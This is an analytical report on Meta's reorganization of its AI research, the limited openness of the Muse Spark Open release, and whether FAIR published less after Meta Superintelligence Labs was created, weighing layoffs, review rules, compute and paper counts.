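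They did not receive anything like Muse Wonder, which Meta had launched shortly before. Kitson wrote that Meta presented it as a frontier model, kept it proprietary and gave no performance data. He contrasted this with Zuckerberg's recent warning, on the podcast *Sources*, that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. The criticism is only partly fair, because in his essay Zuckerberg worried about labs that keep powerful models for their own use, and a company can sell access to a model without giving away its weights. But without performance data, outsiders cannot tell how far Muse Wonder is ahead of the model Meta gave them.

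### What users of Muse Spark Open may do with it

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them for each token, so it runs much faster than its full size suggests. The computer must still hold the whole model in memory. Meta's release post, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), shows it running on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, with a terabyte of memory between them. Most users will access it through a hosting company.

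Meta wrote its own licence for the model, the Muse Model License, instead of using Apache 2.0 as it had for Glimmer. In the post, Meta described the licence as having "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free". This implies that some companies must pay or make a separate agreement with Meta. Meta did not explain in the post which developers can use the model for free, so a business that wants to sell a product built on it would need to check the licence first.

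Other licences show what a commercial limit can look like. Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License*, a company needed Meta's permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users. Meta measured this only for the month before the model's release, so the clause applied to a few giant rivals and exempted any start-up that grew large later. According to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI requires a separate agreement for Kimi K3 from businesses that sell access to AI models, once their revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. Companies that use Kimi K3 internally do not need one. A limit like Llama's would hardly affect researchers or small firms, while one like Moonshot's would affect the hosting companies through which most people reach a model this large.

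The download is also "gated", according to the software company Mixpeek, so users must get access through Hugging Face before downloading the files. The terms apply to copies as well. Unsloth, a company that adapts models for smaller machines, has published its own version, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, which carries the same licence label.

Heise online noted the same problem with Llama. Meta called it open source, but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of the term, did not accept that label, partly because Meta said nothing about the training data. Muse Spark Open also has commercial limits, so "open weights" is the accurate term. Meta mostly used that term in its October announcement, though Zuckerberg still prefers "open source".

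Kitson suggested that the release fits the European Union's AI Act, which spares open-source models some of the paperwork other models need. This is unlikely to be Meta's main motive, because the exemption covers only models that are truly open source and excludes any that pose a "systemic risk". Constantin observed that models near the frontier tend to fall into that category. Wang gave a more convincing reason. He expects open models to dominate the industry and wants their development to stay centred in the United States. He even welcomed the prospect of Chinese developers using Muse Spark Open.

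### "The most capable US open-weight model"

Meta made this claim for Muse Spark Open on 15 October. It may have been right then, but it was out of date by December. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, another model with open weights, along with scores for several competitors. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Ergo solved 74.2 percent of the tasks at the first attempt, compared with 67.3 percent for Inkling 2 Small, from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab, and 56.6 percent for Muse Spark Open. On a private test that Amazon built from its own work, Ergo scored 65.4 and Muse Spark Open scored 28.1.

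Amazon (2026) ran both of those tests itself and had a product to promote, but it also gave results from an independent leaderboard for AutomationBench-AA, a test of how well AI agents carry out tasks. Ergo scored 70.0 and Muse Spark Open 49.7, this time ahead of Inkling 2 Small at 45.6. A separate ranking, the Agent Arena Index, put Ergo first among American open-weight models, four points above Inkling 2 Small, though Inkling was stronger in general chat, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026). Muse Spark Open may do better at other tasks, such as understanding sound and video, but these tests all cover coding or agents, which are what Meta said it had built the model for.

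Meta had limited its claim to American models. In Amazon's DeepSWE results, two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM 5.3, also scored well above Muse Spark Open.

### What outsiders can and cannot learn from the release

Whether Muse Spark Open counts as open research depends on how much Meta has published about its methods and results. Outsiders can learn a good deal from the weights and Meta's announcements, but the gaps are large.

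| Subject | What outsiders can learn | What they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The model's size and structure | Which designs Meta tried first, and why it chose this one |
| Behaviour | How the model performs on any test, and what happens inside it | How it behaved at earlier stages of training |
| Data | Broad categories, from a summary of an earlier version | Which datasets Meta used, how much of each, and what it filtered out |
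| Training method | General descriptions, and tools for further training | The recipe and code that produced the model |
| Failed experiments | Next to nothing | What went wrong and how Meta fixed it |

The October download disclosed the open version's number of parameters and layers, its rules for splitting text into tokens, and the way it routes work among its parts, because nobody can run a model without these. A wiki page, systems-analysis.ru's *Muse Spark (Meta AI)* (2026), lists them among the details Meta had not published about Muse Spark by 10 July. It also lists the amount of text used in training and a full inventory of the data, which weights do not reveal.

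Independent testing is probably the biggest gain, given the dispute over Llama 4's scores. Outsiders who download Muse Spark Open can do work that is impossible through a chat window. They can run every test on one fixed version that Meta cannot change, study the model's internal workings, and see how easily someone could strip out its safety training.

Meta also released code, which helps developers run and adapt the finished model but does not include the code used to create it. One part makes the model run faster on chips from various manufacturers. Another adds Muse Spark Open to TorchTitan, a tool for training large models, so that developers can train it further on worked examples or by rewarding good results.

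Little public information is available about Muse Spark's training data. Meta (2026) published a summary of the data for the model's April version. The summary lists public posts from Instagram and Facebook and material licensed from rights holders, but describes other public sources only as "a range of publicly available datasets". The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, graded the summary in July. AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026) gives it a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Meta did well on user data but very badly on synthetic data (training material generated by AI systems), scoring zero for usefulness there. One sentence in the lab's notes names a different model, apparently by mistake, so the exact scores deserve some caution.

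Meta disclosed the most about its methods in April, when the model was still closed. Its launch post described a test of its new approach to pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of data. Meta's researchers trained a series of small models and fitted a curve relating computing power to performance. They found that the new approach needed less than a tenth of the computing power that Llama 4 Maverick had needed to reach the same level. Meta attributed the gain to better model architecture, optimization and data selection, but did not say what the improvements were, so other labs could neither verify the figure nor reproduce the gain.

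The post also contains one scientific observation. Meta rewarded Muse Spark for correct answers and penalized it for thinking too long. On some tests, including a mathematics competition, the model first improved by reasoning at greater length. The penalty then led it to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, after which it lengthened its reasoning again and improved further. Other researchers can look for this pattern in their own models, but they would have to guess how large the penalty was and what problems Meta trained on.

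There is almost nothing about failures. Meta wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, is "notoriously prone to instability", and that its new system delivered smooth gains. It did not explain what it had changed, which any lab with the same problem would want to know.

### A FAIR release for comparison

By contrast, FAIR released its vision model DINOv3 with a paper and training code as well as weights. DINO stands for "self-distillation with no labels", according to Heise online. In this method, one copy of the model learns to match the output of another, slower-changing copy when the two are given different versions of the same picture.

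The DINOv3 paper also describes a failure. When the researchers trained a large model for a long time, it kept getting better at recognizing whole images but got worse at capturing fine detail. They fixed this with a technique they named Gram anchoring, which keeps the relationships between small patches of an image close to those in an earlier version of the model, from before the decline. Other laboratories can use this account to recognize the problem in their own work and fix it without using Meta's weights. Meta's remark about unstable reinforcement learning does not give them comparable help.

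DINOv3 was not completely open either. FAIR described how it selected the training images from public Instagram posts but did not release the collection. DINOv3 still meets the definition of open research because FAIR published the paper and code. Muse Spark Open does not meet it, although its weights are valuable to researchers.

In Meta's defence, a vision model that scientists use on medical images gives competitors little advantage, while a paper explaining Muse Spark would directly help OpenAI and Google. But Meta took that risk in 2024, when it published a long technical paper on Llama 3, its flagship language model at the time.

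## The view that FAIR was already in decline

Some former FAIR researchers say the lab had been losing people, computing power and standing inside Meta since about 2022, as the company turned toward products that could compete with ChatGPT. In their view, the creation of MSL formalized a decline that had already happened. Rival labs also became more secretive over the same years, so Meta's research might have become less open under any leadership.

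There is good evidence that FAIR lost influence, but much weaker evidence that it published less freely before June 2025. People who believe FAIR was already in decline tend to treat these as a single claim.

### How FAIR lost language models

Meta was still among the leaders in AI research in 2022. Only Meta and Google ranked above DeepMind that year for highly cited AI papers, according to figures from the search start-up Zeta Alpha that Sifted reported. But Meta had begun to move its researchers closer to its products. It broke up the division that had managed FAIR alongside several applied teams and made each team report to a product department, as *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* described. FAIR moved to Reality Labs, Meta's virtual and augmented reality division, and many FAIR researchers left.

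The best-known fight over computing power came next and began inside FAIR. In 2022 a mostly American team released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. A team in Paris was building the much smaller Llama because it believed an efficient model could rival larger ones, and it felt that OPT was getting more than its share of the chips. McKay summarized The Information's account of the dispute in *Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention*. Antoine Bordes, the head of FAIR's Paris office, resigned a week before Llama came out in February 2023. Meta later scrapped OPT and put members of both teams to work on Llama 2. Pineau told The Information that leaders from different parts of the business divided up the computing power about once a month, and she admitted to "some tension".

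The Llama paper had 14 authors, six of whom soon left or announced that they would, and the OPT paper had 19, eight of whom did the same, according to a Wall Street Journal count cited in The Decoder's *Meta reportedly shifting resources from AI research to generative AI for products*. By September 2023 more than half of the Llama authors had left. Two of the departing researchers founded the French company Mistral AI. Many of those who quit were bitter about the fight over chips, according to an extract from The Information on Slashdot. Their departure clearly hurt FAIR, but it is weak evidence that products were crowding out research, because the teams competing with each other were both research teams that had published their work.

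The GenAI group is better evidence. Zuckerberg announced it as a "top-level product group" on 27 February 2023, three days after Llama's release (Axios, *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products*, 2023). Ahmad Al-Dahle led it and reported to Cox, the chief product officer. More than 2,000 employees applied to join, and the group soon had hundreds of people, including several from FAIR. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was also moving hardware from research to the group.

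In the same year Meta closed ESMFold, the kind of project that FAIR's admirers value. ESMFold used a language model to predict the shapes of proteins, 60 times faster than DeepMind's AlphaFold but less accurately. Meta laid off the dozen or so researchers behind it in the spring, according to the Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *Meta abandons protein-folding AI project, focusing on commercial generative AI instead*. Goldman (2024), in *Meta axed his AI biology research team*, says the team was cut in August. Alexander Rives, a former member of the team, founded a company to continue this kind of work and raised $142 million. Two years before MSL existed, then, Meta was already giving up basic science that had no obvious product.

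In January 2024 Zuckerberg combined FAIR with GenAI. Pineau and LeCun, who had reported to Meta's chief technology officer, now reported to Cox, according to McKay's *Zuckerberg Outlines Meta's Grand AI Ambitions, Massive Infrastructure Investments*. One former FAIR leader later called the merger a "blow". FAIR lost independence in the merger, but when Zuckerberg announced it, he also promised that Meta would build general intelligence and "open source it responsibly". Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, thought that Zuckerberg was largely addressing the researchers he wanted to hire and keep.

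Reports differ on when FAIR lost responsibility for Llama. Fortune credited Llama 2 to GenAI in 2024 and to FAIR in 2025, and the work may well have moved from FAIR to GenAI while that model was being developed. GenAI led the later versions. Cox's reorganization in May 2025, a month before MSL was created, left FAIR outside the new structure, but FAIR lost another team, which worked on multimedia (Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025)).

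### "Dying a slow death"

Goldman (2025) interviewed seven former Meta employees, many of whom had worked at FAIR, for *Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say*. The phrase in the title comes from a former employee. The interviews took place in April 2025, in the days after Pineau announced her resignation. The former employees told Goldman that Meta had steadily shifted resources from open-ended research to products since the merger with GenAI, and that FAIR got less computing power than the generative AI teams. Meta refused to confirm or deny this. At least eight top researchers had left in the previous year.

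One man who left in 2021 remembered that researchers could once suggest an idea to their manager and simply start work on it. Another, who left in 2023 to found a start-up, put the lab's peak at around 2019 and thought that Zuckerberg now clearly valued GenAI more. Both knew from experience what FAIR used to be, but they knew its condition in 2025 only as outsiders. Seven people are also a small sample of the former staff of a lab that still had about 1,000 employees. The people Goldman quoted complained about resources and the freedom to choose projects, but none complained that Meta had stopped them from publishing.

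LeCun, who was running FAIR until Meta found a successor to Pineau, told Goldman that "this is most definitely not the death of FAIR" but a new beginning. He argued that because GenAI now handled the products, FAIR could go back to long-term research on machines that understand the world. Pineau said that exploratory research still had strong support at Meta. The company said its commitment to FAIR remained strong, but added that the lab's long-term research would "ultimately allow us to build our best products".

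All three had reasons to sound cheerful, but LeCun's answer is still hard to reconcile with one continuous decline. He later blamed TBD Lab, which did not exist in April 2025, for drawing FAIR into short-term goals. If he meant what he said both times, he thought FAIR still had room for long-term work that spring and lost some of it afterwards.

Some of Goldman's sources accepted or even welcomed the decline. William Falcon, who did part of his doctoral research at FAIR in 2019, said its researchers had enjoyed a "honeymoon period", with a professor's freedom, far more computing power and high pay. He considered the return to products natural. Erik Meijer, a former Meta engineer whose team the company laid off in 2022, thought it would be great if FAIR disappeared. He said companies should fund basic research by giving universities money without conditions, and keep their own labs close to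 their products.

Falcon's view has some historical support. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) cites studies showing that large companies had been retreating from research for three decades, but finds that AI was a striking exception, where they greatly increased their presence. On that reading, FAIR's early years were unusual, and Meta was returning to normal corporate behaviour. However, one of the former FAIR researchers described the shift as cyclical and expected exploratory work to return.

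### OpenAI and Google DeepMind close up

OpenAI retreated from openness first, in March 2023, when it published a 98-page report on GPT-4 that gave no details of the model's size or design, the hardware, the training data or the training method. The report cited competition and safety as the reasons (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge of the company's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong" (quoted in timboucher.ca, *Incoming hot take on this Verge article*). Meta had published its Llama paper weeks before, so the two companies were then moving in opposite directions. By 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source, according to The Decoder.

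Google DeepMind is a closer match for FAIR because it also built its reputation on published science. On 1 April 2025, the day Pineau announced her resignation, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing papers. Researchers had to wait six months before releasing "strategic" work on generative AI and often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Referring to the Google research behind today's language models, one researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now" (quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025)).

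The report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Some said that DeepMind had held back papers that showed Google's models performing worse than others or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models (Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and had updated its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

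DeepMind's later history also resembles FAIR's, even though DeepMind had no equivalent of MSL. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), current and former staff said that work on Gemini, Google's main AI model, was displacing open-ended science. In 2026 DeepMind reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors who remained, three years after Meta laid off its own protein team.

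DeepMind's rules predate the additional review that reporters described at FAIR in autumn 2025. Meta may have copied a rival or reacted to the same pressure, but either way, a research lab could adopt such a rule without Alexandr Wang's involvement.

### What the comparison can show

If every large lab became less open at about the same pace, competition would explain much of Meta's change. Any further loss of openness at Meta would need a cause specific to the company, and MSL would be an obvious candidate.

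The best available measurements cover models, not papers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored companies out of 100 on how much they disclosed about their main models, from training data to safety tests. Meta's score fell by 29 points, or about half, between 2024 and 2025. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Among the six companies in all three editions of the index, Meta ranked first in 2023 and last in 2025.

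By this measure, the labs became less open at different rates, but it would be a mistake to blame MSL for the difference. The researchers had finished scoring by October 2025, six months before MSL released its first model, so they must have scored a model from the earlier organization. Mistral, which had no such reorganization, lost 37 points. Meta may have answered some of the researchers' questions after June. The size of the fall is also uncertain because the researchers changed many of the indicators between the two editions. Still, the index suggests that Meta was disclosing less about its models before MSL could have had much effect on them.

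Papers are harder to compare. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found some evidence that leading companies and universities published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep drop at Google DeepMind. But they did not collect papers from Meta's own website. After adjusting for shared authorship, they credited Meta with 64 papers in just over five years, against 969 for Google DeepMind, so their data probably miss much of Meta's work. Fewer papers also need not mean more secrecy. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) points out that companies may leave research unpublished to protect a commercial advantage, or because nobody wants to write it up.

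Even if Meta became less open exactly as its rivals did, the creation of MSL could still have caused the change at FAIR. Zuckerberg created the division because Meta was falling behind, so competition could have led to the reorganization, which could then have made FAIR less open. Matching declines would show that Meta would probably have become less open in some other way without the reorganization.

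### FAIR without MSL

The effect of the reorganization is the difference between what FAIR released after 30 June 2025 and what it would have released if Meta had never created MSL. The comparison covers papers, code, datasets and model weights, and events up to that day are the same in both cases.

If FAIR was already in decline, comparing the lab in 2026 with its 2019 peak would overstate MSL's effect by including the loss of Llama and the protein team. The spring of 2025 is a better baseline, but using it assumes that the decline would have stopped without MSL. The closest approximation of FAIR without MSL is Cox's structure of May 2025, in which the lab stayed separate and lost only one team. However, Llama 4 would still have failed, and Zuckerberg might have reorganized his researchers differently or added a review like DeepMind's.

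Even if everything Goldman's sources told her about FAIR's decline is true, MSL could still have done serious harm. FAIR could have spent three years losing staff and chips, and then within a few months lost a freedom to publish that its remaining researchers still had. The earlier losses might even have made the later one easier, since a lab with little influence is less able to resist a new rule.

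A few facts would help to separate the two.

| Fact | If the old decline simply continued | If there was also a break in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FAIR's output over time | A steady fall that began before MSL | A sudden drop, perhaps months after June 2025, once papers already under way had appeared |
| Papers that reviewers refused or delayed | About the same share before and after | A clear rise after the new review began |
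| FAIR's staff and computing power | Gradual losses from 2023 | A sudden loss after June 2025 |
| Change compared with rivals | Meta keeps to its earlier path relative to other labs | Meta falls away from that path |

Meta has not published its review decisions or FAIR's share of computing power. Outsiders can count papers, but a drop in 2026 could come from the October 2025 layoffs as easily as from the review. They would need Meta's internal records to tell how much each contributed.

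## How the reorganization could reduce publication

FAIR could have published less after the reorganization even if Meta never banned a paper. Meta added a review before publication, cut the lab's staff, pushed it toward product work, and put its computing power under the executive who ran TBD Lab. The staff cuts are the best documented of these changes, although FAIR's share of them is not publicly known. The evidence for the other three comes mostly from unnamed employees. It shows that researchers were under pressure, but not how much that pressure reduced publication.

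### The additional review

The Information reported in October 2025 that Meta had changed FAIR's rules "in recent weeks" to require additional review of the lab's research before publication. The evidence for the rule came from two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Six people, who may include those two, said that some members of FAIR saw it as a new restriction.

Other outlets besides The Decoder also blurred this. Sherwood News' *Tension emerges between Meta's AI teams* described a new layer of review without saying how many people had confirmed it. heise online went further and wrote that Meta wanted to end the free availability of FAIR's work. The Information had made a much weaker claim, that Meta was pushing FAIR to spend less time on sharing research.

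The word "additional" suggests that FAIR's papers already needed some kind of approval. That would be normal, since most large companies check papers for personal data, patents and licensing problems. A second legal check might add a few days, but a senior manager who asks whether a paper would help OpenAI might block it. The Information mentioned Meta's worry about helping competitors right after describing the rule, which makes a review for competitive harm more likely but doesn't establish it. It is unconfirmed who carries out the review, what standard they apply, how long they take, whether they have blocked a paper, and whether the rule covers code, datasets and weights.

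Meta's denial that it had prevented researchers from publishing can be true even if the report is accurate. The spokesperson issued it within weeks of the change, when few papers could have gone through the new review, and it did not apply to FAIR's future papers.

A reviewer can also seriously hinder open research without rejecting any papers. The main machine learning conferences each take submissions once a year, so a paper that spends three extra weeks in review may miss a deadline and wait months for the next suitable one. Another lab may publish the same idea in the meantime. A reviewer might instead approve a paper on condition that the researchers remove the details of their training data. Meta could then count it as published, but other scientists would struggle to repeat the work.

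Researchers will also adapt to the review. Someone choosing between two projects has a reason to pick the one that will pass easily. If they do, the other paper is never written, so no reviewer sees it. This is probably the hardest effect to detect, even for Meta. DeepMind's six-month wait for strategic papers shows that a company can delay its researchers' papers and still accurately say that it publishes.

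### The layoffs of October 2025

On 22 October 2025 Meta cut about 600 of the several thousand jobs in MSL. Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025) reported that the cuts affected FAIR, the product-related AI teams and the infrastructure teams, but not TBD Lab. Meta confirmed the cuts the same day, according to an Associated Press story in Virginia Business, *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025).

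Wang told staff in a memo that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", and that each person would be "more load-bearing" and have more scope. Axios also reported that the company thought its older AI efforts had become too bureaucratic, and that Zuckerberg had worried for months that they were not producing breakthroughs. These reasons concern speed and results, and in the published extracts Wang did not criticize FAIR's science or its practice of publishing.

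Meta was still willing to pay for researchers, but it wanted them for TBD Lab. The lab had just recruited Ananya Kumar from OpenAI and Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines. It had only "a few dozen" researchers, according to RTÉ. They included many of the company's highly paid recent hires, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025).

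Wang expected most of the 600 to find other jobs inside Meta, and wrote that "we need their skills in other parts of the company". Those moves would have been good for the employees but might not have helped open research. A FAIR scientist who moves to an advertising team will probably stop publishing, while one who leaves for a university or a more open company may keep publishing.

It is not publicly known how many of the 600 job cuts were at FAIR. Neowin's *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs from FAIR and other AI divisions* first attributed all of them to FAIR, then named the other teams a few lines later. The first claim is wrong, because Meta listed three affected units. FAIR had about 1,000 employees in the spring, so a cut of 600 would have removed more than half the lab.

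The true figure is probably much lower. Telegraph.ng's *Meta to cut 600 jobs in Artificial Intelligence* cites reports in The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times that the cuts would mainly hit product and infrastructure teams. If those reports are right, FAIR lost fewer than 300 people. Buntz (2025) noted in *Meta cuts 600 AI roles months after reports of $100M+ offers* that MSL had just under 3,000 employees left afterwards, so Meta had cut about a sixth of the division. A proportional cut at FAIR would have been roughly 170 people, but nothing shows that Wang cut proportionally. Buntz concluded that Meta was scaling FAIR back significantly, and he may be right, though he gave no number for the lab.

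The notices that American employers must file before large layoffs list job losses by place rather than by lab, so they do little to show how many were at FAIR. Meta reported at least 318 losses at its Menlo Park headquarters and, according to GeekWire, 101 in Washington state, which together make up about 70 percent of the total. The Washington notice covered AI researchers, software engineers, data scientists, product managers, privacy specialists and compliance analysts. If any of the privacy or compliance staff checked FAIR's datasets before release, the layoffs may also have slowed approvals. FOX 13 Seattle's *Meta layoffs to hit Seattle, Bellevue, and Redmond* (2025) listed some of the groups that lost people, including AI Assistant, AI Studio and Multimedia. The first two are clearly product groups, and FAIR had already lost a multimedia team in May.

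A few of the laid-off researchers identified themselves. The most senior was Yuandong Tian, the FAIR research director. Another was Jiaxun Cui, whom Tian had recommended for Meta's reinforcement learning team. According to Longport's *Meta layoffs follow-up*, a translated item on an investors' news site, Tian apologized publicly, writing that Cui had done no reinforcement learning research and had been caught in "endless departmental restructuring" before losing the job within months. A new graduate from the same intake, whose post appears in SlashGear's *Meta Is Slashing Hundreds Of AI Jobs*, had started on 18 August, the day before Wang split MSL into four groups. It is unconfirmed whether Cui or the graduate worked at FAIR. If Tian's account is right, though, Cui lost months of research to the reorganization before the layoffs began.

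The way Meta carried out the cuts probably made unfinished papers harder to complete. Buntz reported that the employees formally remained employed until 21 November, but that Meta revoked their internal access at once. A scientist halfway through a project could not finish an experiment or open the code to explain it to a colleague. Those who remained had more to do, and writing up results for outsiders is an easy task to drop.

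### Job cuts in 2026

Meta cut many more jobs in 2026, but it is unconfirmed whether any of the large rounds affected FAIR. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported cuts of about 1,500 jobs at Reality Labs in January, roughly 700 jobs in March, and about 10 percent of the company in May. GeekWire put the May round at about 8,000 positions and named Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, advertising and infrastructure among the teams affected in Washington state. A round that large could easily have included FAIR, but the company-wide percentage is a poor guide to the cuts in one lab.

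Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, reported in August that Meta had also explored going further by cutting some teams by up to 60 percent and giving their work to AI agents, then cancelled a second wave of layoffs when the agents did less than it had hoped. Even a cancelled plan can affect research if employees hear about it, because they have less reason to start a two-year project if they may not be there to finish it.

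One small departure may have affected FAIR directly. In October 2026, Meta let go of the employees it had hired from the security start-up Virtue AI, four months after they arrived. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spokesperson Andy Stone attributed the split to clashing work styles. Sanmi Koyejo, one of Virtue AI's founders, had joined in June to work under Rob Fergus at FAIR. If Koyejo was among those who left, which is unconfirmed, the lab lost a senior specialist in AI security before the appointment could have led to many papers.

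### Pressure to work on products

Product work can reduce publication by taking up researchers' time and by giving the company a reason to keep their results secret. A scientist who spends six months fitting a new training method into Muse Spark may do excellent work that exists only as internal code and a few documents, so there is no paper for a reviewer to refuse.

The Information's report, LeCun's complaint about short-term goals and Wang's August memo are reasonable evidence that Meta applied this pressure. Pressure also came from investors. Analysts told Fortune (2025) that investors mostly wanted products that would keep people engaged and sell more advertising, and saw superintelligence as a means to that end. Investors would have wanted this even without MSL, but the new structure exposed FAIR more directly to their demands because FAIR's director now answered to the person who trained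 the models behind those products.

The effect should differ by field. Meta has much less reason to withhold a dataset on molecules than a better way to train language models. But work on the dataset is harder to justify when managers have to cut jobs, and Meta laid off the team behind ESMFold, its protein-structure model, in 2023. FAIR's scientists could therefore lose the freedom to publish work that is useful to the company and lose funding for work that is not.

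Researchers can work closely with a product team and still publish, as Meta's paper on Llama 3 showed. If their managers let them publish, FAIR's researchers might even write better papers after seeing their ideas tested at TBD Lab's scale.

### Control of computing power

A machine learning paper often needs large experiments to be convincing. Researchers can test an idea on a small model with little compute, but other scientists will want to know whether it works on a big one. Some discoveries also require large experiments. With a tenth of the chips, FAIR's DINOv3 team might never have seen its model lose fine detail, and would then have had no solution to publish.

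According to Buntz, people familiar with Meta's AI unit told CNBC that FAIR and the product-oriented teams were competing for computing resources, and that colleagues considered the unit "bloated". TechRepublic's *Meta Cuts 600 Jobs in AI Division to Streamline Operations* (2025) also described the competition, but it relied on the same CNBC report, so it is not independent evidence. The competition goes back at least to the fight over chips that McKay described.

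MSL changed who settles such disputes. In 2023, leaders from across the business divided up the chips together. Since August 2025, the heads of FAIR and MSL Infra have both reported to Wang, who also leads TBD Lab, so he can make the final decision when FAIR and TBD Lab want the same chips. He might still be generous to FAIR, since he wants its ideas. But he has a reason to favour experiments that could improve Meta's next model over those that would only make a good paper.

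How Wang has divided the chips is unconfirmed, so the argument about computing power is the weakest part of the case that MSL reduced publication. The layoffs may even have helped some of the researchers who stayed, if FAIR kept its allocation and fewer people shared it. Plenty of good research also needs little computing power, including the mathematical work on why models like LeCun's succeed or fail.

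### A hypothetical paper, from idea to release

Suppose four FAIR researchers have an idea in September 2025 for training a video model with half the usual data. They want to publish a paper, the code and the weights. The dates and events below are invented, apart from the October layoffs.

| Date | Stage | What happens | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Choosing the project | Their manager agrees, because the method might help Meta's assistant understand video | Products |
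| October 2025 | Small tests | Meta lays off the person who wrote the training code; the others need a month to work it out | Staff |
| December 2025 | Large experiment | TBD Lab is training its next model, so the team waits until February for enough chips | Computing power |
| March 2026 | Results | The method works, and two of the three researchers spend the spring adapting it for TBD Lab | Products |
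| June 2026 | Draft | A reviewer asks them to remove a section on selecting data and to wait until Meta's next model is out | Review |
| October 2026 | Release | The paper appears without the code or weights | Review |

The paper comes out perhaps eight months late, and other researchers cannot easily reproduce it. Nobody rejected it, though, and Meta could truthfully say that it had not prevented anyone from publishing. The project could also have ended much earlier if the manager had refused it in September, the researchers had given up while waiting for chips, or TBD Lab had needed all three of them permanently.

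If each of the four causes alone would let 80 percent of such papers come out complete and on time, and the causes acted independently, only 41 percent would get past all four (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Abolishing the review would raise that to just 51 percent, so a lab could drop the rule its scientists most resented and still publish far less than before. In reality the causes are linked, since a method that TBD Lab wants will probably get its chips sooner and then face a stricter review.

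A FAIR chemist planning a new dataset on molecules would face almost the opposite risks. The review should be quick, but the chemist would first have to persuade a manager in a division devoted to superintelligence to pay for the work, and might fail.

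## How FAIR's published output changed

The available counts don't show whether FAIR published more or fewer papers after the reorganization. They cover Meta as a whole, use incompatible methods and mostly stop too early. FAIR's large releases are easier to follow. Through the autumn of 2025, FAIR kept releasing papers with code and weights, including work on vision and speech and even a language model for programming. But almost all of that work must have begun before MSL existed, and much less is confirmed about 2026.

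### Counts of Meta's papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, has a database of companies' AI activity. In December 2024, its *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker* ranked Meta tenth among 691 companies, with 3,032 AI papers, apparently over ten years. According to ETO's *Documentation*, a company gets full credit for any paper with at least one author from that company, and the dataset includes yearly figures as well as totals.

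Those yearly figures end too early to answer the question, though they would otherwise suit it well. ETO last updated them on 14 October 2025, eight days before Meta's layoffs, and archived the dataset in May 2026. Some of the dataset's sources also lag by months or years. ETO's separate count of papers at top conferences omits ICLR, which, with NeurIPS and ICML, is one of the three main machine learning conferences.

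Other long-run counts are no more helpful. COKI's *Meta (United States)* lists about 5,800 publications on all subjects from 2000 to 2025. Poleg's *Companies Publishing the Most AI Research* compares 2021–2025 with the previous five years, so a drop in late 2025 would be hidden by the earlier years' papers. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), based on the PDFs of conference papers, credits Meta with 98 papers and Google with 57, but in ETO's data Google's parent company has nearly four times as many papers as Meta. The choice of method can change which company ranks higher, so it could also reverse a trend.

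Counts for single conferences are more recent but just as hard to compare over time. Analytics Vidhya's *5 Top Papers of NeurIPS 2024 that you Must Read* (2024) gives Meta 2.47 percent of contributions to that conference without explaining the figure. The shares it lists for Meta and seven other institutions all fit whole numbers out of 811, with Meta at 20. The conference had more than 4,000 papers, so the percentages probably cover only those selected as "orals" and "spotlights". *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) analyses all the accepted papers at NeurIPS 2025 and counts each institution once per paper, but gives no number for Meta. Even if it did, the number would not be comparable with the 2024 figure, which probably covers only selected papers.

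SuanNi's *Tsinghua Tops ICLR 2026; Chinese Universities Claim Top Five* credits Meta with 14 oral papers at ICLR 2026, one fewer than Microsoft and one more than MIT. The article's regional totals add up to 549 orals, but Paper Copilot's *ICLR statistics* lists only 223, so SuanNi seems to count many papers more than once, perhaps once for each institution. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) also names Meta among the leading American companies at the conference but gives no figure.

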